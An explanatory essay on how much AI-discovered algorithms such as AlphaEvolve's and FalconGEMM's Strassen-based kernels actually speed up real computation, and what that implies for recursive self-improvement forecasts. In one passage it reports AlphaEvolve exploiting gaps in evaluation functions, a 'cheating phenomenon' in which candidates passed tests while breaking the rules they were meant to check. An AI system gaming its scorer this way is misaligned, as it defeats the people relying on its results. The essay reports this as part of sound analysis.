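# The practical value of AI-discovered algorithms and what it implies for recursive self-improvement

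## What makes one algorithm faster than another, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. Most tasks can be done by many different algorithms. There are dozens of ways to sort a list of names, for example, and they all produce the same result, but on a long list one may take a second and another a week. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for faster algorithms for common tasks, because small savings add up when computers do a task billions of times a day. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found algorithms that beat several long-standing records, including one from 1969. AI models also run on algorithms, so some forecasters see these results as the start of AI improving itself.

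That reading depends on a record-breaking algorithm saving time or money on a real machine, but the way researchers measure speed doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Counting steps

Computer scientists usually start with the operation count, the number of arithmetic steps an algorithm performs. The count normally grows with the size of the input, called n, such as the number of names on a list or rows in a table. To compare algorithms across input sizes, they look at the asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows as n grows without limit.

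Computer scientists use "big O" notation to describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for some fixed numbers c and n₀, it takes at most c × n² steps on every input where n is at least n₀. The notation leaves out how large c and n₀ are. An algorithm that takes 3n² steps and one that takes 3,000,000n² steps both run in O(n²) time, although the second does a million times as much work. The number multiplying n², here 3 or 3,000,000, is called the constant factor.

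Leaving out the constant factor lets a researcher work out on paper how an algorithm will behave, because the growth rate, unlike the constant, mostly does not depend on the machine or the programmer. In the blog post *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton counts this kind of prediction among the field's great achievements. But an algorithm with a better growth rate is not always faster on inputs of the sizes people actually have.

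Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n × log₂n steps. (The term log₂n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1: about 10 when n is a thousand, about 20 when n is a million.) In big O terms the new method wins easily, with O(n log n) against O(n²). The actual counts look like this:

| Input size n | Old method, n² | New method, 1,000 × n × log₂n | Fewer steps |
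|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 664,000 | Old, by 66 times |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Old, by 10 times |
| 13,747 | 189 million | 189 million | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 billion | New, by 50 times |

To find where the two methods tie, set the formulas equal and divide both sides by n, which leaves n = 1,000 × log₂n. This can be solved by starting with a guess and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. Starting with 10,000 gives 13,288, then 13,698, and the answer soon settles at about 13,747. If every step takes the same time, this is the crossover size, the input size above which the new algorithm is faster than the old one on a given machine. Someone whose inputs never exceed 5,000 items is better off with the old method, even though the new one scales better.

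In practice, some steps take longer than others. If a programmer tunes the old method so that each of its steps takes a tenth as long, the crossover size rises from about 13,700 to about 174,000, even though neither operation count has changed. Tuning on that scale is common. In the discussion under Lipton's post, programmers put the crossover size for Strassen's 1969 matrix multiplication algorithm anywhere from the tens to above 1,000, depending on the machine and on how carefully written the competing program was.

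Sometimes the crossover size is larger than any input that occurs in practice. Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan named algorithms like this galactic algorithms. They have the best known asymptotic running time, but nobody uses them. Lipton thinks they still have value, because one may contain a technique that later makes a practical algorithm possible, or may disprove a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm could be. Neither benefit reduces computing costs at the time of discovery.

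### Where AI models spend their arithmetic

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices finds each entry of the answer by pairing the numbers in a row of the first with those in a column of the second, multiplying each pair, and adding up the results. For two n-by-n matrices, the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the whole job takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is a billion multiplications.

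Language models do this constantly. A model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in matrices, and it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. Processing text mostly means multiplying those lists by those matrices. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) sets out the count for one layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. If B is the number of text sequences the model processes together, s the number of tokens in each and h the length of the list for each token, one pass through the layer takes

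24Bsh² + 4Bs²h operations.

Both terms consist entirely of matrix products. The larger comes from multiplying tokens by the stored weights, and the smaller from comparing the tokens in a sequence with one another. With lists of 12,000 numbers and sequences of 2,000 tokens, the comparisons add less than 3 percent.

Training repeats this work on an enormous scale and adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. The forward and backward passes together take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, according to *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on AI models of living cells. Its estimate of training compute leaves out the remaining operations in each layer, such as rescaling numbers to a standard range, because they need much less arithmetic.

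Moving data also takes time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer, on the graphics chips (GPUs) of the day. Matrix products made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. The other operations did almost no arithmetic but took the remaining 39 percent, mostly to move numbers between the chip and its memory. Engineers call such operations memory-bound because their speed is limited by how fast data can be moved, whereas compute-bound operations are limited by the speed of arithmetic. Ivanov and colleagues made the layer train 1.3 times as fast by reorganizing the data movement without changing the mathematics.

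Chips and software have changed a good deal since 2020, so the 61 percent is not a figure for today's models. The gap between the two percentages still matters when judging a new algorithm. If matrix multiplication had taken no time at all, that layer would have run about 2.6 times as fast, far short of the 500 times one would predict from the operation count.

When a chip runs a finished model, moving data from memory can take up an even larger share of the time. A model that writes text produces one token at a time, so it multiplies each weight matrix by a single list of numbers rather than by another large matrix. As *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) explains, the chip then performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight it loads. An algorithm that saves multiplications does little to speed up a chip that is waiting for data. Serving many users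 at once reduces this problem because the chip can reuse each weight it loads.

### How an AI searches for algorithms

In automated algorithm search, an AI proposes programs, a test scores them, and the system keeps the best and varies them, repeating the cycle. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). To start, a person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts the system may change. They also write an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and returns a score.

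From there the loop runs on its own. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for a language model. The model writes a change to one of them. The evaluation function runs the changed program, and the system stores the result in the database for later rounds. Small, quick tests eliminate weak candidates, which leaves more computing time for longer tests of promising ones; Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Newer systems follow a less fixed routine. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), the AI decides when to inspect the code, edit it and run a test.

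The score still determines which candidates survive, so the evaluation function is the most important thing a person contributes. AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness," according to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used it. If the test has a gap, the search tends to find it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" when AlphaEvolve was run on 67 mathematical problems. Some problems, for instance, required a quantity to stay positive everywhere, and a test that checked only a finite set of points let through candidates that broke the rule between them. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its own evaluation function, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes, but it can produce a program that returns the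 wrong type of data and happens to get a high score because of how someone wrote the test.

A test can also work perfectly but measure something other than speed. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that multiply small matrices, and scored candidates on how few multiplications they needed. The score ignored extra additions and inefficient data movement, so the winning algorithms would not necessarily run faster on a chip. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve a matrix multiplication kernel (a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip) that Google uses in training its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to cut large matrices into blocks, and candidates were scored on the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips, for matrix shapes collected from real users. This kind of search is very unlikely to produce a galactic algorithm,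 which is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. However, its gains are usually modest because it starts from code that experts have already tuned.

### From better algorithms to self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI's improvements to AI make it better at finding the next improvements. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could help design a more intelligent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a whole research organization of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can improve itself this way, without any single program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, for an AI designing and developing its own successor with no human help. The broader definition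 suits algorithm discovery better, because a person can keep choosing the problems and writing the tests while the gains compound.

Forecasters are interested in AI-discovered algorithms because they could create a feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, those algorithms make AI cheaper to run or more capable, and the improved AI finds more algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this loop that covers AI research as a whole. It estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on AI hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of training algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together, these give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in what the paper calls effective compute. Algorithms get so much attention because they contribute the largest factor, and the only one that needs no new chip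 factories or new money. If automated search could double that factor from 3 to 6, the yearly increase in effective compute would also double.

A loop like this could in theory produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to slow it eventually, but do not know at what point. One source of doubt is the last link in the loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that systems that make training more efficient do not make the research process itself more efficient. Cheaper training can still help the next search indirectly, by freeing up chips or funding a stronger model, but how much it helps depends heavily on the size of the saving.

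An AI-discovered algorithm supports a forecast of recursive self-improvement only if it is correct, it runs faster on inputs that occur in practice, someone deploys it, and it reduces the time or compute needed for the whole job.

Some discoveries are easier to verify than others. A computer can completely check a recipe for multiplying small matrices, because the recipe is exact algebra. Code for a chip is harder to check. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a program that Google uses to run AI models, the system compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

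An algorithm is faster in practice if it beats the program people would otherwise run, on the machines and input sizes they use. Its crossover size, above which it becomes faster, must be below those sizes. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

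A faster algorithm may go unused if engineers cannot maintain it. Google chose a short formula from AlphaEvolve, rather than a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning, to assign jobs to machines in its data centers. The formula performed better, and engineers could also read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

Speeding up one step of a job shortens the whole job by a smaller percentage, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up 10 percent of the running time and a new algorithm makes it twice as fast, the whole job gets 5 percent shorter, and even an infinitely fast version could not save more than 10 percent. AlphaEvolve made a Gemini kernel 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues accurately describe this as a case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process," but the computing it freed for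 the next round of search was about 1 percent of a training run.

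## Why is Strassen's 1969 algorithm still not the default for multiplying matrices?

Strassen's algorithm is a good test of what a lower operation count is worth, because engineers have had since 1969 to turn it into fast programs. It uses fewer multiplications than the school method, and it does save time on the right chip with large enough matrices. But the libraries that chip makers supply still use the school method, tuned for each chip. One round of Strassen's algorithm can save at most an eighth of the multiplications, and its extra additions often use up much of that saving. It also brings larger rounding errors and needs code written for each chip.

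### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Two matrices A and B can each be cut into four equal blocks. A₁₁ is the top left block of A, A₁₂ the top right, A₂₁ the bottom left and A₂₂ the bottom right, and the same labels apply to B and the product C. The school method computes the top right block of C as A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Each of the four blocks of C takes two block multiplications and one block addition, so the full product takes eight multiplications and four additions.

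Strassen's algorithm computes seven products, which Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, write as follows:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four blocks of the answer:

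- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

The top right block is the easiest to check. M₃ + M₅ expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the school method's formula. The other blocks work the same way, with more terms to cancel.

Strassen's algorithm therefore saves one block multiplication but needs 18 block additions instead of 4. In theory, this is worthwhile even for small matrices. Multiplying two blocks with n/2 rows and columns takes about 2(n/2)³ operations, while adding them takes only (n/2)², so the algorithm uses fewer operations overall once n is larger than 15. A later variant by Shmuel Winograd needs only 15 additions. Benson and Ballard (2014) note in *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* that any scheme for 2-by-2 blocks needs at least seven multiplications, and that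 any scheme with seven needs at least 15 additions.

The seven block products are themselves matrix multiplications, so a program can apply the same trick to each, and to the smaller products inside those. Every level halves the size of the blocks and multiplies the number of products by seven. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, which gives 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications of single numbers, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the school method. For n × n matrices there are log₂n levels, so the number of multiplications is 7 to the power log₂n, which equals n to the power log₂7, or about n^2.807. The additions affect the constant factor but not the exponent.

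The constant factor in Strassen's operation count is large enough to matter. When the recursion goes down to single numbers, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 7n^2.807 − 6n² operations by Benson and Ballard's formula, against 2n³ − n² for the school method. Strassen's algorithm therefore needs more operations than the school method at n = 512 and only 8 percent fewer at n = 1,024. Practical programs stop the recursion after one to three levels and multiply the remaining blocks with an ordinary library.

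One level of Strassen's algorithm uses 7/8 of the usual multiplications, a saving of 12.5 percent. Two levels use 49/64, a saving of 23.4 percent. Most papers report speedups, and a program that takes 7/8 of the time runs 8/7 times as fast, so the maximum speedup is 14.3 percent for one level and 30.6 percent for two. A program could reach these limits only if the extra additions took no time.

### Why the additions take so long

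Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² numbers, because the chip has to read two matrices from memory and write one back. That is 2n/3 operations per number moved. Adding two matrices moves the same 3n² numbers but takes only n² operations, which is a third of an operation per number, however large the matrices are. AI chips can do dozens or hundreds of operations in the time it takes to move one number, so large multiplications are compute-bound on them, while additions are always memory-bound.

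Strassen's algorithm thus replaces work that chips do quickly with work that they do slowly. Benson and Ballard measured the effect on a 24-core Intel server, using matrices of 64-bit numbers and up to three levels of recursion. With six cores, Strassen's algorithm beat Intel's library by 25 percent on matrices with about 15,000 rows. With all 24 cores, the advantage fell to about 5 percent. Going from one core to 24 made multiplication almost 24 times as fast but memory only about five times as fast. On long, narrow matrices, where additions take a larger share of the time, Intel's library was usually faster.

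The same experiments show that operation counts predict running time poorly. Some schemes add the same two blocks more than once, so a program can save an addition by computing the sum once and storing it. But it must then write the sum to memory and read it back. Benson and Ballard calculated that storing a sum reduces the total data moved only if the sum appears at least four times, and in several of their tests the version with fewer additions ran slower. They also built a scheme with an exponent of 2.775, compared with Strassen's 2.807. This was the lowest exponent anyone had achieved in a working program at the time, but the scheme ran far slower than Intel's library on matrices with 13,000 rows.

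Storage is a related problem. If a program stores all the block products at once, each level of recursion multiplies the space they need by 7/4. In Dayton and Baker's tests, an ordinary three-level Strassen program used nearly 13 times as much memory as the standard library, and its running time rose steeply once the matrices became large. They solve this by applying the next level of recursion to only four of the seven products. The program can then reuse the same storage at every level, and on a single thread it needs space for 2.25n² numbers, however deep the recursion goes.

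That change also gives up the better growth rate. The number of multiplications in Dayton and Baker's version grows as n³, as in the school method, and approaches 75 percent of the school method's count as levels are added. On one thread of an Apple M2 processor, it still took 80 percent of the standard library's time at three levels, with crossover sizes of about 500 for one level, 750 for two and 2,500 for three. On this machine, a smaller constant factor helped more than a smaller exponent. But a single thread is a favorable test, since Benson and Ballard's advantage shrank when more cores shared the memory.

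### Why the answers are less accurate

Strassen's algorithm can be less accurate than the school method because computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits, and take A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 0.001234 and B₂₂ = 1,000. The school method correctly computes the top right entry of the product as 1 × 0.001234 + 0 × 1,000 = 0.001234. Strassen's algorithm computes it as M₃ + M₅. M₃ is 1 × (0.001234 − 1,000) = −999.998766, which the machine rounds to −1,000. M₅ is (1 + 0) × 1,000 = 1,000, so the machine returns 0 instead of 0.001234.

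Strassen's algorithm guarantees that the error in any entry is small relative to the largest numbers in the two matrices. An error of 0.001 therefore counts as small if a matrix contains 1,000 elsewhere. The school method has a stronger guarantee, in which the error in each entry depends only on the row and column that produced it. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* cites a proof by Webb Miller that any algorithm with this stronger guarantee needs at least n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices. A better scheme can reduce the errors in Strassen's algorithm, but it can't provide the stronger guarantee with fewer than n³ operations.

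The possible error also grows with each level of recursion. In Richard Brent's analysis of Strassen's algorithm, the bound on the error becomes 12 times as large each time the recursion doubles the matrix size (reviewed in Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025, *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*). For the school method, the bound grows as n², so it becomes 4 times as large per doubling. Each level of Strassen therefore makes the worst-case error about three times as large relative to the school method, and three levels make it 27 times as large.

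Errors in practice are usually much smaller than these bounds, and several techniques can reduce them. A program can first rescale the rows and columns so that no entry is far larger than the rest. According to *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012), this makes the error bounds comparable to those of many other standard matrix computations, and using Strassen inside a larger calculation often doesn't make the result less accurate. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) cites work that mixes different variants of the algorithm within one calculation. Dumas and colleagues found a more accurate version with seven products. Its growth factor, on a different measure of error from Brent's, is within 2.6 percent of the lowest possible.

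AI models tolerate a lot of rounding error, which is why they can run on 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers. But general libraries also serve engineers and scientists, whose calculations may need the school method's stronger guarantee on rounding error. Since a library's developers can't know which kind of user will call it, they have good reason to keep the school method as the default and offer Strassen's algorithm as an option.

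### A different program for each chip

A textbook version of Strassen's algorithm is usually slower than a good library. *MAC Performance and Algorithmic Optimization in Matrix Multiplication Workloads* (Negasa, Mohamed and Ghani, 2026) tested a Python version, which was slower than the widely used NumPy library at every size up to 512. On the larger matrices, it was also slower than a plain program using the school method. Matrices up to this size are too small to show much about Strassen's potential, but the test does show how much of a library's speed comes from the way it uses the chip.

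The successful versions do the additions as part of work that the chip has to do anyway. A fast program for the standard method already copies pieces of each matrix into buffers in small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units. Huang, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS*, used these buffers, so their version needed no extra workspace. It was practical for small matrices and ran faster than the standard method even on an Intel chip running 240 threads.

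Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, then did the same for a graphics chip, Nvidia's V100. Their kernel adds two blocks while loading them and adds each finished product directly to the answer. One level ran up to 1.11 times as fast as Nvidia's library, close to the maximum of 1.14, and the crossover size was 1,536, down from at least 7,168 for the best earlier program. Two levels reached 1.19 times, with a crossover size of 7,680. Using the new method for both levels could have needed up to 1,900 gigabytes per second from the chip's memory, which supplies 900, so they used an older method that needs more storage for the outer level.

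These results are for 32-bit numbers on the V100's ordinary arithmetic units, which can do 15.7 trillion operations per second. AI developers use the chip's tensor cores, special units for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, which can do 125 trillion. Because multiplication is eight times as fast there, Strassen's algorithm would save less time by avoiding some of it, while its additions would still rely on the same memory.

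This work has to be redone for every new chip and number format. In *FalconGEMM*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are roughly a hundred useful multiplication schemes, ten kinds of hardware, five number formats and a thousand ways to set up each program, which together make millions of possible versions. Vendors have had little outside pressure to write these versions. The LINPACK benchmark, which is used to rank the world's supercomputers, forbids fast multiplication algorithms, and Benson and Ballard suspect that this rule has drawn effort away from such algorithms.

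Engineers can also spend their time improving the school method. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes kernels that use this method and are tuned to particular Nvidia chips. They beat the best setting of Nvidia's library by 4.94 percent on a B200, a data-center chip, and by 2.12 percent on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Gains like these raise the baseline a Strassen program has to beat.

### FalconGEMM

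FalconGEMM, which Zhu and colleagues published in May 2026, is software meant to automate this work (GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication). Six of the thirteen authors are at the Chinese company Tencent, and two are at Nvidia. The software generates a program for each combination of scheme, chip and number format. The scheme can be Strassen's algorithm or one of many that AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found with reinforcement learning.

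All of these schemes run in four stages:

1. Add and subtract blocks of A to form one combined block for each multiplication, which means seven for Strassen.
2. Do the same with the blocks of B.
3. Multiply the pairs of combined blocks.
4. Add and subtract the products to form the blocks of C.

A simple program writes its results to main memory after every stage and reads them back for the next. FalconGEMM loads each piece of A once and forms all seven combinations from it on the chip. It also merges the last two stages, adding each piece of a product to the answer as soon as that piece is computed, so the seven full products never go to main memory. The combined blocks of A and B still go there, because the chip has too little internal storage to merge everything.

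Small scheduling problems nearly cancelled out the gain. The Nvidia H20 has 78 processors that work in parallel. For matrices with 4,096 rows, Strassen's algorithm creates 1,792 pieces of work, which would take 23 rounds if the processors shared them evenly. FalconGEMM's first design kept the pieces in groups of seven, which divided the work unevenly and took 28 rounds, about 22 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues fixed that by splitting some groups between two processors, but the processors then read from widely separated parts of memory. This pushed the chip to its power limit and slowed its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz. A third version reordered the work so that neighboring processors used neighboring data, and it was reliably fast.

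Before each multiplication, FalconGEMM estimates how long every available scheme would take and picks the fastest, using the school method if none beats it. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 960 matrix shapes, combining each of 24 weight-matrix shapes from two language models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5) and a video generator (HunyuanVideo) with 40 input lengths from 512 to 20,480. The table shows the average gain over the best standard library for each chip. FP8, BF16 and FP32 store each number in 8, 16 and 32 bits.

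| Chip and number format | Gain over all 960 shapes | Gain where FalconGEMM chose a fast scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, FP8 | 7.59% | 11.20% |
| Nvidia H20, BF16 | 7.50% | 11.06% |
| Nvidia A100, FP32 | 11.82% | 17.03% |
| AMD processor, FP32 | 12.17% | 12.55% |
| Intel processor, FP32 | 12.94% | 14.33% |
| ARM processor, FP32 | 17.85% | 17.85% |

The paper's headline range of 7.59 to 17.85 percent leaves out the slightly lower BF16 result. The top figure comes from an ARM server processor, which few people would choose for running a large language model. FalconGEMM also beat AlphaTensor's own software by 12.41 to 55.61 percent. Both programs draw on the same collection of schemes, so most of that difference must come from the programming.

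Part of FalconGEMM's gain over standard multiplication comes from Strassen's algorithm, and part from having other schemes to choose from. In a separate test on the H20 with simulated workloads in BF16, FalconGEMM was about 19.31 percent faster than standard multiplication and 11.37 percent faster than Strassen's algorithm. Dividing 1.1931 by 1.1137 suggests that Strassen alone was about 7 percent faster than standard multiplication. In another test, on square matrices, FalconGEMM could use only one level of Strassen and beat Nvidia's library by a similar margin, 7.83 percent on average.

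The remaining 11 percent doesn't measure what AI-found schemes added. Zhu and colleagues' example for workloads with a lot of arithmetic is a 4-by-4 scheme with 49 multiplications, the same number Strassen's algorithm needs when applied twice. The gains on square matrices also reached 17.13 percent, but the multiplications saved by one level of Strassen can account for at most 14.3 percent. Something else must have contributed to the 17.13 percent gain, most likely Nvidia's library running below its top speed at that matrix size.

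Zhu and colleagues also timed the three models during prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes its whole input at once. Replacing the standard multiplications in the models' linear layers, which contain the weight matrices, sped up prefill by an average of 11.46 percent on the H20 in FP8, 12.24 percent on the H20 in BF16 and 18.12 percent on the A100 in FP32. A whole job rarely speeds up by more than the improved step does. The likely reason it did here is that a finished model's weights never change, so FalconGEMM can combine the blocks of the weight matrices once, in advance, rather than during every multiplication. The combined blocks take up 1.75 times as much memory as the original weights.

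The gain doesn't carry over to the next stage, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. That stage is memory-bound when the chip serves a single user, so FalconGEMM switches back to standard multiplication. Training is a more promising use because it involves large multiplications throughout, but the weights change after every step, so the program would have to keep recombining them. Zhu and colleagues didn't time a training run. They report an error about 17 percent lower than that of AlphaTensor's software, but don't compare their error with that of standard multiplication.

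### How large do the matrices have to be?

FalconGEMM's test for whether a scheme is worth using also makes it possible to estimate the crossover size on chips that Zhu and colleagues didn't try. Let A have M rows and K columns, and let B have K rows and N columns. Suppose a scheme cuts A into p × q blocks and B into q × r blocks, and uses R multiplications. The scheme is faster if

2MNK(1 − R/pqr) ÷ [MK(1 + R/pq) + KN(1 + R/qr) + MN] > F/β,

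where F is the number of operations the chip can do per second and β is how many numbers it can move to or from memory per second. The top of the fraction is the number of operations saved, and the bottom is the quantity of numbers that the extra stages move. The scheme pays off if it saves more operations, for each number moved, than the chip could have done in the time the move takes.

For square n-by-n matrices and one level of Strassen, p, q and r are all 2 and R is 7. The top becomes 2n³ × 1/8, or n³/4. The bottom becomes n² × (2.75 + 2.75 + 1), or 6.5n². Dividing gives

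n/26 > F/β,

so the crossover size is 26 times the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. The H20 can do 148 trillion BF16 operations per second and move 4.0 trillion bytes. A BF16 number takes up two bytes, so β is 2.0 trillion, the ratio is 74 and the crossover size is 26 × 74 = 1,924.

The same inequality gives the percentage of time saved at any size n as 12.5 percent × (1 − crossover size/n). The saving is zero at the crossover size and half of the maximum at twice that size. The table below shows the results of both formulas for the H20, the A100 and the H100, using the bandwidths from Zhu and colleagues for the first two and Nvidia's published specifications for the rest. The H100 figures are for the SXM version, the faster of its two main versions.

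| Chip and number format | Operations per second (trillions) | Numbers moved per second (trillions) | Ratio | Crossover size | Time for n = 8,192, compared with the school method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP32 | 19.5 | 0.4 | 49 | about 1,300 | 11% less |
| H20, BF16 | 148 | 2.0 | 74 | about 1,900 | 10% less |
| A100, BF16 | 312 | 0.8 | 390 | about 10,100 | 3% more |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 1.675 | 590 | about 15,400 | 11% more |

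These estimates assume that each chip does arithmetic at its full rated speed, but real chips often fall short because of power limits. If an H100 ran at 70 percent of its rated speed, its crossover size would drop to about 10,700. The formula fits the available measurements fairly well. For the H20, it predicts a Strassen speedup of 7 percent at n = 4,096 and 11 percent at n = 8,192, and the measured average on square matrices was 7.83 percent. For the V100 in FP32, it gives a crossover size of about 1,800, while Huang and colleagues measured 1,536 with a kernel that moves less data.

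Faster arithmetic makes Strassen's algorithm less useful because the multiplications it avoids would have taken less time, while the additions take as long as before. For 16-bit numbers, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed on Nvidia's chips rose from 278 on the V100's tensor cores to 390 on the A100 and 590 on the H100, and the crossover size also rose, from about 7,200 to 15,400. A model that represents each token as a list of 12,000 numbers is very large, but multiplying two 12,000-by-12,000 matrices on an H100 would still be slower with Strassen. Developers also divide big models among many chips, which leaves each chip with smaller matrices.

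The H20 is an exception to the trend. Nvidia designed it for sale in China under US export controls, which limited arithmetic speed much more tightly than memory speed. Its arithmetic is less than a sixth as fast as the H100's and its memory is slightly faster, which makes it close to ideal for Strassen's algorithm. The A100 would be a harder test in BF16, but Zhu and colleagues report A100 results only in FP32, where its arithmetic is 16 times slower and a speedup is much easier to achieve. They did not test an H100.

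A prefill stage that is 11 or 12 percent faster is a worthwhile saving for a company that runs its models on H20s, as many in China do. The same software would probably do much less on an H100. Combining the weights in advance removes one term from the inequality and lowers the requirement from n/26 to n/15, but the crossover size for square matrices in BF16 would still be about 8,900. Below that size, FalconGEMM would use the school method, according to its own test.

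## Before AI, how often did better algorithms on paper become faster programs?

Researchers have published faster algorithms for decades, but nobody seems to have counted how many came into use. The closest thing to a count is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 113 textbook problems. For 30 percent of the problems, with inputs of a million items, better algorithms cut the number of steps faster than hardware sped up. These gains are on paper, because the survey compared growth rates and didn't time any programs. In a few fields, above all optimization, researchers have timed old and new programs on the same machine. The gains there were larger and came mostly from decades of small practical refinements.

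### What galactic algorithms are good for

Strassen's algorithm can beat the school method on some machines, but a galactic algorithm doesn't beat its rivals on any input that occurs in practice. Lipton's post *Galactic Algorithms* gives an extreme example. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a large class of questions about networks can be answered by polynomial-time algorithms, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the constant factors multiplying that power are enormous. The computer scientist David Johnson joked that, for any network that fits in the known universe, the 70th power of its number of points would be smaller than one of these constants.

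Lipton values galactic algorithms for their techniques and for the supposed limits they disprove. He adds that one may become practical when computers change. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, for example, needs a large quantum computer. A galactic algorithm may also be the first in a series of improvements that ends with a practical one.

It can be hard to tell which algorithms are galactic. One reader of the post suggested Craig Gentry's 2009 scheme for computing on encrypted data as an example, but the cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied that somebody had already implemented it.

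### Records with no practical use

In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in O(n log n) steps. This was the best known growth rate until OpenAI published a slightly better AI-found variant in October 2026. The method taught in school takes O(n²) steps, but for very long numbers, software already uses an algorithm that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971, which takes O(n × log n × log log n) steps. Compared with that algorithm, Harvey and van der Hoeven removed only the log log n factor, which is about 5 for a number with a billion binary digits and about 6 for one with a billion billion.

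The new algorithm's constant factor slows it down by far more than that, partly because it uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions. In their proof, Harvey and van der Hoeven use the new method only for numbers with more than 2^(1729^12) binary digits, a count that itself has more than 10³⁸ digits. They chose that threshold to keep the proof simple, so the true crossover size is probably much smaller. Harvey hopes that refinements will make the method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

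The AKS primality test, which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published in 2002, decides whether a number is prime. It was the first test that always gives the right answer, provably runs in polynomial time and depends on no unproven conjecture. Its rivals each lack one of those properties but are much faster. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number against randomly chosen values. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each check, so the chance that it passes 40 is below one in 10²⁴, which is good enough for cryptography. People who need certainty use elliptic curve primality proving, which is fast in practice, although nobody has proved that it always will be.

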